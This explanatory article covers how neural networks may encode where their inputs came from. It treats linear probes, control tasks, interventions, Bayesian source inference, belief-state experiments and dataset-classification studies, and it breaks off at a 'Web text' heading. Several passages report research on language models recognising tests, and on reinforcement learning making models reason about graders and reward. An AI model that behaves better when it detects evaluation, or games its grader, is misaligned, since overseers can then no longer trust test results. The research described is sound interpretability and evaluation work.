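# Do Neural Networks Internally Represent Where Their Inputs Came From?

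## What it means for a network to represent the source of an input

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples. An input's *provenance* is its history, including which person or program produced it, who collected it, and who sent it to the network and for what purpose. A *source* is one particular origin among those being compared, such as one hospital, dataset or author. Researchers in several fields have looked for traces of provenance in the numbers that networks compute internally, for practical reasons. A network that reads X-rays might base its output on which hospital an image came from instead of on the lungs, and a language model that recognises a safety test might behave better in it than elsewhere.

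Take a 200-word summary of a textbook chapter on cell division, which somebody pastes into a language model. One can ask four things about its origin:

- Which corpus does it belong to? The same text could sit in a collection of textbooks, in a crawl of the web, or in both.
- How did it get into that corpus? A scan of a printed page leaves stray hyphens and misread letters. A copy of the publisher's file does not.
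- Who wrote it, the textbook's author or another language model?
- Why did somebody send it? A student may want an explanation, or a researcher may want to see how the model handles a test item.

The answers can differ for the same text. A machine-written summary, for instance, can end up in a textbook corpus. If the student and the researcher paste exactly the same words with no surrounding text, no network can distinguish the two cases, because it receives the same input both times.

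### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through several dozen layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The pattern of activations that stands for an input at a given layer is a *representation* of that input. As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains, the activations at one position can depend on those at earlier positions but never on later ones, and the model computes its answer from the activations at the last position after the final layer. If a question follows a summary, whatever the model has computed about the summary can reach the answer only through the positions after it. Image networks also have layers, but with regions of the picture in place of tokens.

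A claim that a network represents a source is incomplete without a layer and a position. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) add in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that whether such a claim holds also depends on the dataset and on how the researcher defines the property. Their example is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple classifiers on its activations told white pieces from black with 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours". "Corpus A" and "corpus B" are also categories chosen by a researcher, and a network may group its inputs differently.

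The usual instrument for reading activations is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a network that itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. For two sources, A and B, a logistic probe computes

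p(A | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is an offset. The researcher collects activations for inputs of known source, uses an optimiser to find the w and b whose predicted probabilities best fit the labels, and then scores the probe on inputs not used for fitting. With more than two sources, a softmax (a version of σ for several classes) replaces σ.

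A difference-of-means probe needs no optimiser. The researcher averages the activations for each source and subtracts one average from the other:

θ = μ_A − μ_B, and p(A | h) = σ(θ · h), for activations centred on zero.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why one might prefer this. Suppose that a second feature varies in the data independently of the label, and that its direction in activation space is not at right angles to the direction of interest. Logistic regression then tilts its weights to cancel the interference, so it may classify well and still point the wrong way. In their experiments on true and false statements the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but changing the activations along the difference of means had more effect on the model's answers. (Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix, θ · Σ⁻¹h, restores the tilt for classification,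 and this is the old method of linear discriminant analysis.)

A probe's score reflects how easily a linear classifier can extract information from a layer, rather than how much information the layer holds. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can only preserve or lose the information about the input that it receives from the layer before. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image network, their probes' error in identifying the object in a photograph fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. They also found that probe error can fall across layers without any training. On images of handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network reduced it from 8% to 2%.

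### AUROC and d′

A probe gives every input a score, and the *AUROC* summarizes how well those scores separate the sources. It is the probability that a random positive case (here, a machine-written text) scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Suppose four machine-written summaries score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and four human-written ones score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible machine-human pairs, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that shows, for each possible threshold, what share of the machine-written texts the probe would catch and what share of the human-written ones it would wrongly flag. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof that this area equals the probability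 defined above.

Psychologists often prefer *d′* ("d-prime"), which Laubrock computes from the same quantity:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC),

where z gives the point on a standard normal curve below which that share of the curve lies. For 0.75, z is 0.67 and d′ is 0.95. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Zero is guessing. Reverse every score in the example and the AUROC becomes 0.25 and d′ becomes −0.95, which means that the order is upside down. A judge who is merely biased towards answering "human" does not get a negative d′, because a bias moves the threshold for all texts alike and leaves their order alone. The measure also has a ceiling that depends on the number of texts (3.64 for 100 pairs in Laubrock's version), so differences between very good scores mean little. Neither number depends on how common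 each source is, and for that reason neither shows how many alarms would be false when one source is rare.

### Four claims that people run together

"The network knows where this text came from" can mean any of the following:

- The input carries the signal. Something in the text differs between the sources.
- The source is *decodable*. A probe can recover it from the activations.
- The network *uses* it. Altering that information inside the network changes the output.
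- The network can report it. Its answers, when somebody asks, track the true source.

If the network receives only the input, decodability implies that the input carries the signal, because layers add no information. The other inferences can fail. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a framework for auditing benchmarks, states two of these gaps as propositions. First, information can be present even though no readout can recover the state in question. For example, a representation that stores only the square of a number reveals the number's magnitude but not its sign. Second, a readout can recover a variable that the classifier's output does not depend on.

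In practice, most trouble comes from confusing information that can be decoded from a network with information the network uses. Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the category of an object a person sees can be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

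Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show the gap in about the cleanest case possible. They trained a network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00 (R² is the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction accounts for). They then took the activations h for one state, and replaced their component along the probe's direction u with the component from another state, h*:

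h_new = h + u (u · h* − u · h).

If the network used the energy, its prediction should have moved with the energy of the donor state, but the correlation was −0.01. The same swap did move the output of a readout trained to predict the pendulum's turning point from those frozen activations (correlation 0.97). We would expect that readout to depend on the energy, since the turning point is equivalent to it, but the result shows that the near-zero correlation was not caused by a failed swap.

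The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model infers the expertise of the person it is talking to. A probe detected the inferred expertise best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect. The same change past the middle of the network had most of the expected effect. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers will not carry over. Researchers commonly intervene at the layer with the best probe score, which here would have led them to conclude wrongly that the model does not use the information.

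A network that uses the source of a text to predict its next word might still be unable to report that source. Laubrock found a similar gap outside provenance, using negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes decoded whether the statements were true at or near maximum accuracy in every model, but the answers of several base models (language models before the later training that makes them assistants) did not reflect this. The later training fixed those answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of gap in test recognition. Its probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones but barely predicted what the models said about whether a prompt was a test.

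A model's failure to report a change to its activations is informative only if the change left a trace it could have reported. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can detect such changes, but first trains a probe to confirm that the trace exists. In one model the probe was right 95.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The paper concedes that this is not quite enough, because the probe read activations at the layer of the change, and a report would have to form in later layers.

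### Checks, and what each one rules out

An **input-only baseline** is a classifier trained on the raw input, with no access to the network. Laubrock trained several on the same texts as the probes, using short runs of characters, single words and word pairs, and 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. If such a baseline matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network computed anything beyond the surface of the text. The network may still represent the source, because the baseline tests only whether the source can be predicted from the input, not whether the network uses that information.

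**Shuffled labels and control tasks** help check whether the probe, rather than the network, learned the task. In the simpler test, the researcher shuffles the source labels and retrains the probe. Accuracy above chance then suggests a leak or overfitting. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a harder test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

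| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe scored only a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but it gained the ability to memorise almost anything. This is a major argument for keeping probes linear.

The design is easy to adapt to questions about where an input came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would help it to answer directly. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well by using position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The probes' mean AUROC was higher than that of the within-position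 shuffle by 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong, because the probe may be reading a *confound*, a feature that varies together with the source. Such a probe would still do much better on the real labels than on random ones. Low selectivity, in turn, may not show that the property is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method did surprisingly well on a control task (74.48%), although other tests had marked it as selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. Those labels follow word identity, which activations hold, so the activations could help a probe predict them.

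**Matched inputs** control for confounds by holding other features equal. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) describe the usual problem in *Beyond Decodability*. Many words occur almost only as nouns or only as verbs, so a probe for grammatical category may be detecting the word itself. Similarly, a probe for machine authorship may be detecting length or topic. Marks and Tegmark matched true and false statements by building them on one template, and Laubrock had a model write newspaper articles with the same facts, length and number of paragraphs as the human originals. Matching removes only the confounds that researchers thought of. It also cannot be complete for authorship, because identical texts would leave nothing to detect, and whatever differences remain determine what the probe measures. The match can be much closer for occasion of use, because the researcher can keep the question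 and change only what surrounds it.

Shen and colleagues propose a statistical alternative for cases where matching is impractical. They reverse the usual probe by predicting the activations from a list of known features, then remove one feature at a time to measure how much worse the prediction gets. This separates correlated features only if they are on the list. The method is observational, so it does not show whether the network uses them.

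**Transfer to new data** catches features that correlate with the label in only one dataset. Marks and Tegmark had reason to worry that a truth probe might be detecting how plausible a sentence sounds. The correlation between truth and the probability the model assigned to the text was 0.85 for their plain statements about cities but −0.63 for the negated versions, so a probe for plausibility would tend to get the negations backwards. Some earlier truth probes had failed on sentences with the word "not". Laubrock uses a weaker form of this check, keeping each human text and all its machine versions together in either training or testing, so recognising the topic can't explain success on the test set. Testing on a new corpus, another hospital or another text generator is a stronger check that rules out far more alternative explanations.

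**Intervention on activations** is the only one of the five checks that directly tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher adds a vector to the activations (*steering*), deletes a direction, or swaps in values from another input, and sees how the output changes. Any large enough push will change something, so its effect has to be compared with the effects of equally large pushes in other directions. Laubrock used 100 such directions, of which 50 were random and 50 were differences between random halves of the same class. A direction that works well as a probe can have surprisingly little effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split a truth probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false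 answer was most sensitive. Deleting features of this shared kind flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features.

If deleting a piece of information from a network has no effect, the network may still use that information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets. Nesting depth was decodable, but deleting its direction did not reduce accuracy, whereas blocking the single connection from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that depth and distance nevertheless help to compute where that connection points. Hu and colleagues add that later parts of a network can compensate for a deletion, and that when an intervention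 does have an effect, it shows that a component matters but not what it does.

### Is a high probe score evidence of a linear representation?

Alain and Bengio's untrained layers raise a more basic doubt about linear probes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that a very wide network makes almost any smooth property of its input linearly decodable, whether or not the network has learned anything about that property. If a network passes its input through enough random nonlinear functions, some weighted sum of their outputs will approximate the property.

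A high score is then compatible with two different geometries. The activations might be close to a linear function of the factors, f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x), where z holds the factors and the remainder ε is small. The paper calls this a *linear world model*. Or the activations might form a large curved structure that is mostly unrelated to the factors but still contains a faint linear signal of them. To distinguish the two, the paper regresses the activations on the factors and measures how much of the variation they explain. It also checks whether the factors line up with the main directions of variation, and whether a probe transfers to data of another style.

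In a simulation with two known factors, random networks reached a forward R² near 1 at a width of about 100 units, matching trained networks, but their backward R² levelled off near 0.2. Trained networks 1,024 units wide had a perfect forward R² with or without a penalty that kept the weights small, but their backward R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it.

Real image networks fell in between. The paper's main test used DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, on drawn scenes with 12 known positions of people and animals. The forward R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy, which rose to 0.66 after better tuning of the probe. The backward scores were 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one. When the drawing style changed, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and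 from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one, so training had added something that survives a change of style. On photographs of faces, trained networks reached about a third of the highest backward score that their activations allowed, and untrained ones about a tenth. On two standard benchmarks of simple objects, however, the trained networks decoded the factors better than the untrained ones but had lower backward scores.

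The paper concludes that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation, since a network that packs many features into few dimensions can make a linear probe fail even when each feature has its own direction. The standard of a linear world model is stricter than provenance requires. There is no reason to expect the corpus a text came from to account for most of the variation in a language model's activations, and a source could occupy a single direction with little variation and still affect the output. A low backward score would therefore not be evidence that the source is undecodable or unused. But the untrained copy, with random weights, yielded an R² of 0.66, so a probe score for a source should be compared with the score from an untrained network of the same design before it is attributed to training.

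## Why training to predict would make a network track sources

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a corpus that many people and programs wrote. The texts usually aren't labeled by source, but the rules of probability still give a reason to expect a well-trained model's activations to vary with the source.

### The best forecast is an average over sources

Suppose that a corpus mixes texts from several sources, and that each text comes from one source from beginning to end. Let P_s be the probabilities that a reader who knew source s perfectly would give to its tokens. The best possible forecast is then

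P(next token | text so far) = Σ_s P(s | text so far) × P_s(next token | text so far).

The first factor is the probability that the text comes from s, given the tokens so far. The second is the forecast if s were known to be the source. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used this idea early on to explain how language models pick up a task from a prompt. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same sum for hidden variables of any kind, from the style of a text to the settings of a mathematical task.

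Training pushes a network towards this forecast because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, split the expected loss of any predictor Q into two parts:

expected loss of Q = expected loss of the best forecast + expected D(best ‖ Q).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q's probabilities are from the best ones and is zero only if they agree. A network that ignores the source incurs this extra loss wherever knowing the source would improve the forecast. Since the network computes its forecast from its final activations, two texts that call for different forecasts must produce different final activations.

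The argument does not strictly imply that the network stores P(s | text so far) as a separate quantity, or in a form that a linear probe could read.

### How the evidence adds up

With two sources, A and B, it is easiest to follow the log-odds:

log [P(A | text) / P(B | text)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ_i log [P_A(x_i | earlier tokens) / P_B(x_i | earlier tokens)].

Each token x_i adds its log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the token is more likely under A and negative if it is more likely under B.

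Take a symbol, say the semicolon, that makes up 3% of tokens in source A and 1% in source B. Assume that the sources are equally common and alike in every other way, and that tokens are independent. A semicolon adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.0986 to the log-odds. Any other token takes away a little, since ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204. After 100 tokens with three semicolons, the log-odds are

3 × 1.0986 − 97 × 0.0204 ≈ 1.32,

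and the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.32)), or about 0.79. Other counts give other forecasts:

| Semicolons in 100 tokens | Log-odds for A | Probability of A | Forecast that the next token is a semicolon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.04 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| 1 | −0.92 | 0.28 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.79 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.55 | 0.97 | 2.9% |

Training rewards a network only for getting the last column right, but to do that, the network has to distinguish a text with one semicolon from one with five.

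If A is the true source, each token adds an average of 0.013 to the log-odds. After 1,000 tokens the log-odds would be around 13, or about 500,000 to 1, so even a faint difference identifies the source in a long enough text. But knowing the source improves prediction only slightly. A network that always forecast 2% would have a loss 0.0027 nats per token higher than one given the source (a nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

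### Belief states

Two texts can lead to the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts after it. For example, there might be three sources in which semicolons make up 1%, 2% and 3% of tokens. A reader who is sure the text comes from the 2% source forecasts a 2% chance of a semicolon, and so does a reader who thinks the other two sources are equally likely. If a semicolon comes next, the first reader still forecasts 2%, but the second now gives the 3% source a probability of 0.75 and forecasts 2.5%.

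Predicting a whole text well therefore takes more than predicting the next token. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. They place two histories in the same *predictive state* if every possible continuation is as probable after one as after the other. A predictor can treat such histories as the same without losing accuracy, even if they came from different sources.

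Researchers have tested whether networks hold such states with hidden Markov models, which emit tokens while moving at random between hidden states. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a *belief state* η, a list with one probability for each hidden state, and update it after each token x:

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**).

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T^(x) is the probability of emitting x and moving to state j, starting from state i. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. A text from a single fixed source is the special case in which the hidden state never changes. If its tokens are also independent, T^(x) has P_A(x) and P_B(x) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the update is the same as the semicolon calculation.

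Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the belief states of Mess3 form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations at the end of the network to the correct belief states, and its predictions reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually over training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

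Mess3 is a weak test in one respect. Its belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, so a linear probe can't distinguish a network that represents one from a network that represents the other.

A second process in the 2024 study is more informative because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token forecast. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-token forecasts (0.31). This geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers, so searching one layer at a time would have missed it.

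The theory is firmer for recurrent networks, which must carry everything they need forward in their state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, and Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore does not require the linear geometry, though training tends to produce it.

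### Training on several sources

Riechers and colleagues calculated the expected loss at each position in a text when the training data come from several sources, then trained transformers to check the result. In one test, each sequence came from one of N coins with different biases. With few coins, the excess loss eventually fell exponentially with the number of flips. With very many, it fell roughly as 1/(2ℓ) nats after ℓ flips, so halving it took twice as many flips. In another test, "Mr." came before "Wonka" in one source and before "Dursley" in the other. The trained network was unsure which name would follow the first "Mr." but confident once a name had appeared. A single token can therefore identify the source if no other source contains it, but sources that differ only in how often tokens appear take longer to tell apart.

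Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internals of two-layer transformers trained on sequences from K Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the source of a sequence is the chain that produced it. For small K, the network averaged information about neighbouring pairs of states into a single vector, which it combined with the current state to make its forecast. During training, the vector's information about the chain rose towards the maximum of log₂ K bits. A linear decoding analysis suggested that the vector represented the probability of each chain rather than the raw pair statistics. When the researchers took the vector from a chain B sequence and inserted it while the network read chain A, the forecasts followed chain B, so the network was using the source information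 that could be decoded from the vector.

When trained on more than about 94 chains, the network instead learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and copy the frequencies of the states that followed them. This method works for any chain, including new ones, and doesn't require identifying which chain is present. With enough further training, networks went back to recognising individual chains, but only if there were no more than about 7,000, a limit estimated by extrapolation.

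The lower threshold depended on how quickly the network learned each of the two methods, and it roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the copying method. A probe might still tell the chains apart in a network that copies, because the copied frequencies differ, but the network would have no separate state for the chain. The figures of 94 and 7,000 come from a tiny network and are a poor guide to a large language model, which has far more capacity and also far more sources to learn. But a large model may also be able to predict well from a text's own statistics without identifying its source.

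Feder and Urbanke compared transformers with the best possible forecast. They trained one network on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins of every bias. When both were tested on 20% and 80% coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the theoretical difference of 2.290 bits. In a harder test, they mixed three families of sources, each with 64 symbols, and did not label which family each sequence came from. After four tokens, four-layer networks came within about 0.005 bits of the best possible forecast. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the best loss does not establish that a network computes the probabilities of the sources. Of these three studies, only the one by Gibson and colleagues addresses that question directly.

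### From toy processes towards real text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) ran a similar experiment with text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered its activations along one of eight directions, changing direction about every 20 tokens. A new 110-million-parameter transformer then trained on the text alone.

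A linear probe on the new network recovered about half the variation in the ideal belief state (R² of 0.49). The probe correctly identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ideal observer who knew the writing model and the rule for changes reached 76.2%. Each token carried an estimated 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, several times more than in the semicolon example.

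One of Jerpelea's two control networks was trained on text without any steering. Its R² was low, although it too identified the direction more often than chance. The other was trained on the same eight directions, with a different rule for which could follow which, and still reached an R² of 0.41. So most of the main network's score came from recognising the traces of each direction, and only a little from learning their usual order. Recognition is what matters for provenance, because a document's source usually stays the same throughout.

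Balcells and colleagues tested whether existing language models form belief states about a process that appears only in the prompt. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. Inserting a different belief state shifted the models' predictions towards those it implied, while inserting random ones did not.

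These numbers should be discounted somewhat. The researchers chose processes that the models already predicted well. In three of the four families of processes, activations from sequences with little or no memory also gave surprisingly high R² values. And because next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, the interventions may have worked only by changing the part of the belief state that determines those probabilities. The experiment also concerns the hidden state within one process, so it does not test whether the models identify which corpus an ordinary document came from.

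A real document has several kinds of provenance at once, such as an author, a publisher and a date. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of this in which five independent hidden processes jointly determined each token. Tracking every combination of their states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 10. The activations settled at around 10 dimensions, and the processes occupied subspaces at right angles to one another. Early in training, networks tended to use this layout even when the processes were not fully independent, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. If language models did the same with authors and dates, a linear probe for one would be less affected by the other.

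### Where the argument runs out

Training to predict does not push a network to encode a source that doesn't help prediction. In the formula, if P_A and P_B assign the same probabilities after a given text, shifting weight between A and B does not change the prediction. This happens, for example, when two corpora contain the same textbook summary with the same words before and after it. More often the sources will differ slightly, and telling them apart may improve prediction too little to matter compared with everything else the network could learn. A probe may still find the source, as it might in an untrained network, but training to predict would not be the reason.

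The inference also concerns the *apparent* source, because a perfect imitation of source A gets the same probability as real text from A. Early evidence can also mislead the predictor. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analysed a predictor trained on several groups of tasks and found that a few examples in the prompt can point to the wrong group, so errors rise before they fall. They offer this as a plausible explanation for a similar rise in real language models.

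Text from a source outside the training data is harder to predict, because the predictor must still divide all its probability among the sources it knows. Feder and Urbanke tested this by scrambling the labels of the symbols. After 1,024 tokens, a network's excess loss was 2.309 bits per token, almost the same as the 2.299 bits of an ideal predictor that kept its old assumptions. According to the theory, about 2.24 bits per token would remain however long the text became.

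Networks may also fall short of the best forecast. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) showed that the gradient, which determines how training changes a network, is nearly zero at certain partial solutions, such as predicting from only the last token when the last three matter. Training can stall at these solutions for a long time. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the source's hidden structure, and it took eight layers and more training to come close to the optimum.

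The largest gap between the 2024 belief-state experiments and language models is scale. The experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of tokens and no known list of sources. Shai and colleagues expect that a complete belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress it. It is not yet clear from theory whether the compressed state would still include a document's source.

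### Why a test is different from a corpus

The corpus that a text belongs to can affect the words in it, and pretraining rewards a network for learning this. Whether a prompt is a test or ordinary use depends on why somebody sends it to a finished model. During pretraining, nobody is testing the model or asking it for help. Every text is there for the same purpose, so tracking that purpose cannot improve the network's predictions.

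Pretraining rewards a network for recognising text that *looks* like a test. The web has exams with answer keys, benchmark questions and articles about how researchers evaluate AI, and an answer key continues differently from a conversation. A model could easily learn a representation of exam-like text during pretraining, and many real tests would activate it. But an old exam question that a student pastes in would also activate it, and a test written as an everyday request might not.

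The evidence from base models fits either reading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that the base versions of Olmo 3, an open model, already separated test prompts from ordinary ones. But the ordinary prompts came from real chats and the test prompts from benchmarks, so the models could have separated them just by recognising the dataset.

The separation became stronger after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, and changed little after that. Later training with reinforcement learning could also reward the distinction more directly, because a grader scores the model's outputs and the model may score better if it works out what the grader wants. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.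 That version mentions being in a test roughly twice as often.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied an OpenAI model after reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. In some scenarios, its reasoning about evaluation and reward had become so elaborate that they found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. Both observations concern what models write, so they do not show whether the extra training created a new internal distinction or made the models more likely to mention one they already had.

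## Classifiers trained to name the dataset

A network can represent the source of an input only if the source left some trace in that input. To measure the trace, researchers label examples by dataset, train a classifier on the labels, and count how often it names the right dataset for new examples. If two datasets A and B supply equally many examples, no classifier can beat

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P_A, P_B), with TV(P_A, P_B) = ½ Σ_x |P_A(x) − P_B(x)|.

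P_A(x) is the probability of drawing the input x from dataset A. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if each input is as likely in one dataset as in the other, and 1 if the datasets have no input in common. An accuracy of 87% implies a distance of at least 0.74. Any kind of difference between the datasets counts towards this distance, so a change in file compression can raise it as much as a change of subject.

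### Photographs

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced the test as "Name That Dataset!" They took 12 image collections popular in object recognition research, trained a linear classifier on simple hand-designed features of 1,000 images from each, and tested it on other images from them. It named the right collection 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Much of this was unsurprising, since some collections focused on city streets and others on single objects. So they repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five collections. The classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. The cars differed between collections, with one showing them mostly from the side and another including many racing cars.

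Researchers then spent a decade building much larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (photographs from the sharing site Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web). They trained a modern image network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It named the correct dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

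They also tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and the lowest score came from a trio containing both DataComp and LAION, which were both drawn from Common Crawl and filtered in similar ways. A classifier could even distinguish ImageNetV2 from the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection, although the makers of ImageNetV2 had tried to follow the exact procedure used to collect those images. It was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

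People are much worse than networks at naming the dataset. Twenty researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy on the YFCC, CC and DataComp task. A network with only 7,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) reached 72.4%.

As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC alone and treated them as separate datasets. The network could memorise small samples perfectly, but on new images it was right about 33% of the time. Memorising therefore can't explain the main result. They also blurred the images, added noise or distorted the colours in both training and testing, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They took this as evidence that the network used more than low-level traces such as compression artefacts.

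### What is left when an image loses its detail

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) tested which kinds of information reveal an image's collection. The researchers converted images from the same three collections into partial forms and trained a new classifier on each form. Their training runs were shorter, so the baseline for comparison is 82.0%.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
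|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Copy rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Depth map | 73.1% |
| Coarse shapes and shading only, in grey | 70.4% |
| Map of object and surface types | 69.8% |
| Long written caption | 66.1% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| A single average colour | 48.5% |

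A classifier can name an image's dataset nearly three times out of four from a depth map, which records how far each point is from the camera but no colour or texture. It can also use a caption alone, without the image. Even the average colour helps, mainly because YFCC photographs are darker. When Zeng and colleagues cut images into 16-by-16-pixel patches and shuffled them, accuracy barely fell, so the classifier can recognise the dataset from small regions without the overall layout.

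The scores can't be added up because they overlap. A photograph of a beach, for example, has a typical depth map, typical colours and a typical caption. A high score for one form, such as depth, shows only that the form contains enough information to identify the dataset. A classifier trained on whole photographs might not use that information.

YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds, and CC has more indoor scenes. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in each image named the correct dataset about 52% of the time. Zeng and colleagues trace some of these differences to how people built the collections. Flickr users upload personal photographs and landscapes, for example, while DataComp's makers kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, where one object tends to fill the frame.

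### Web text

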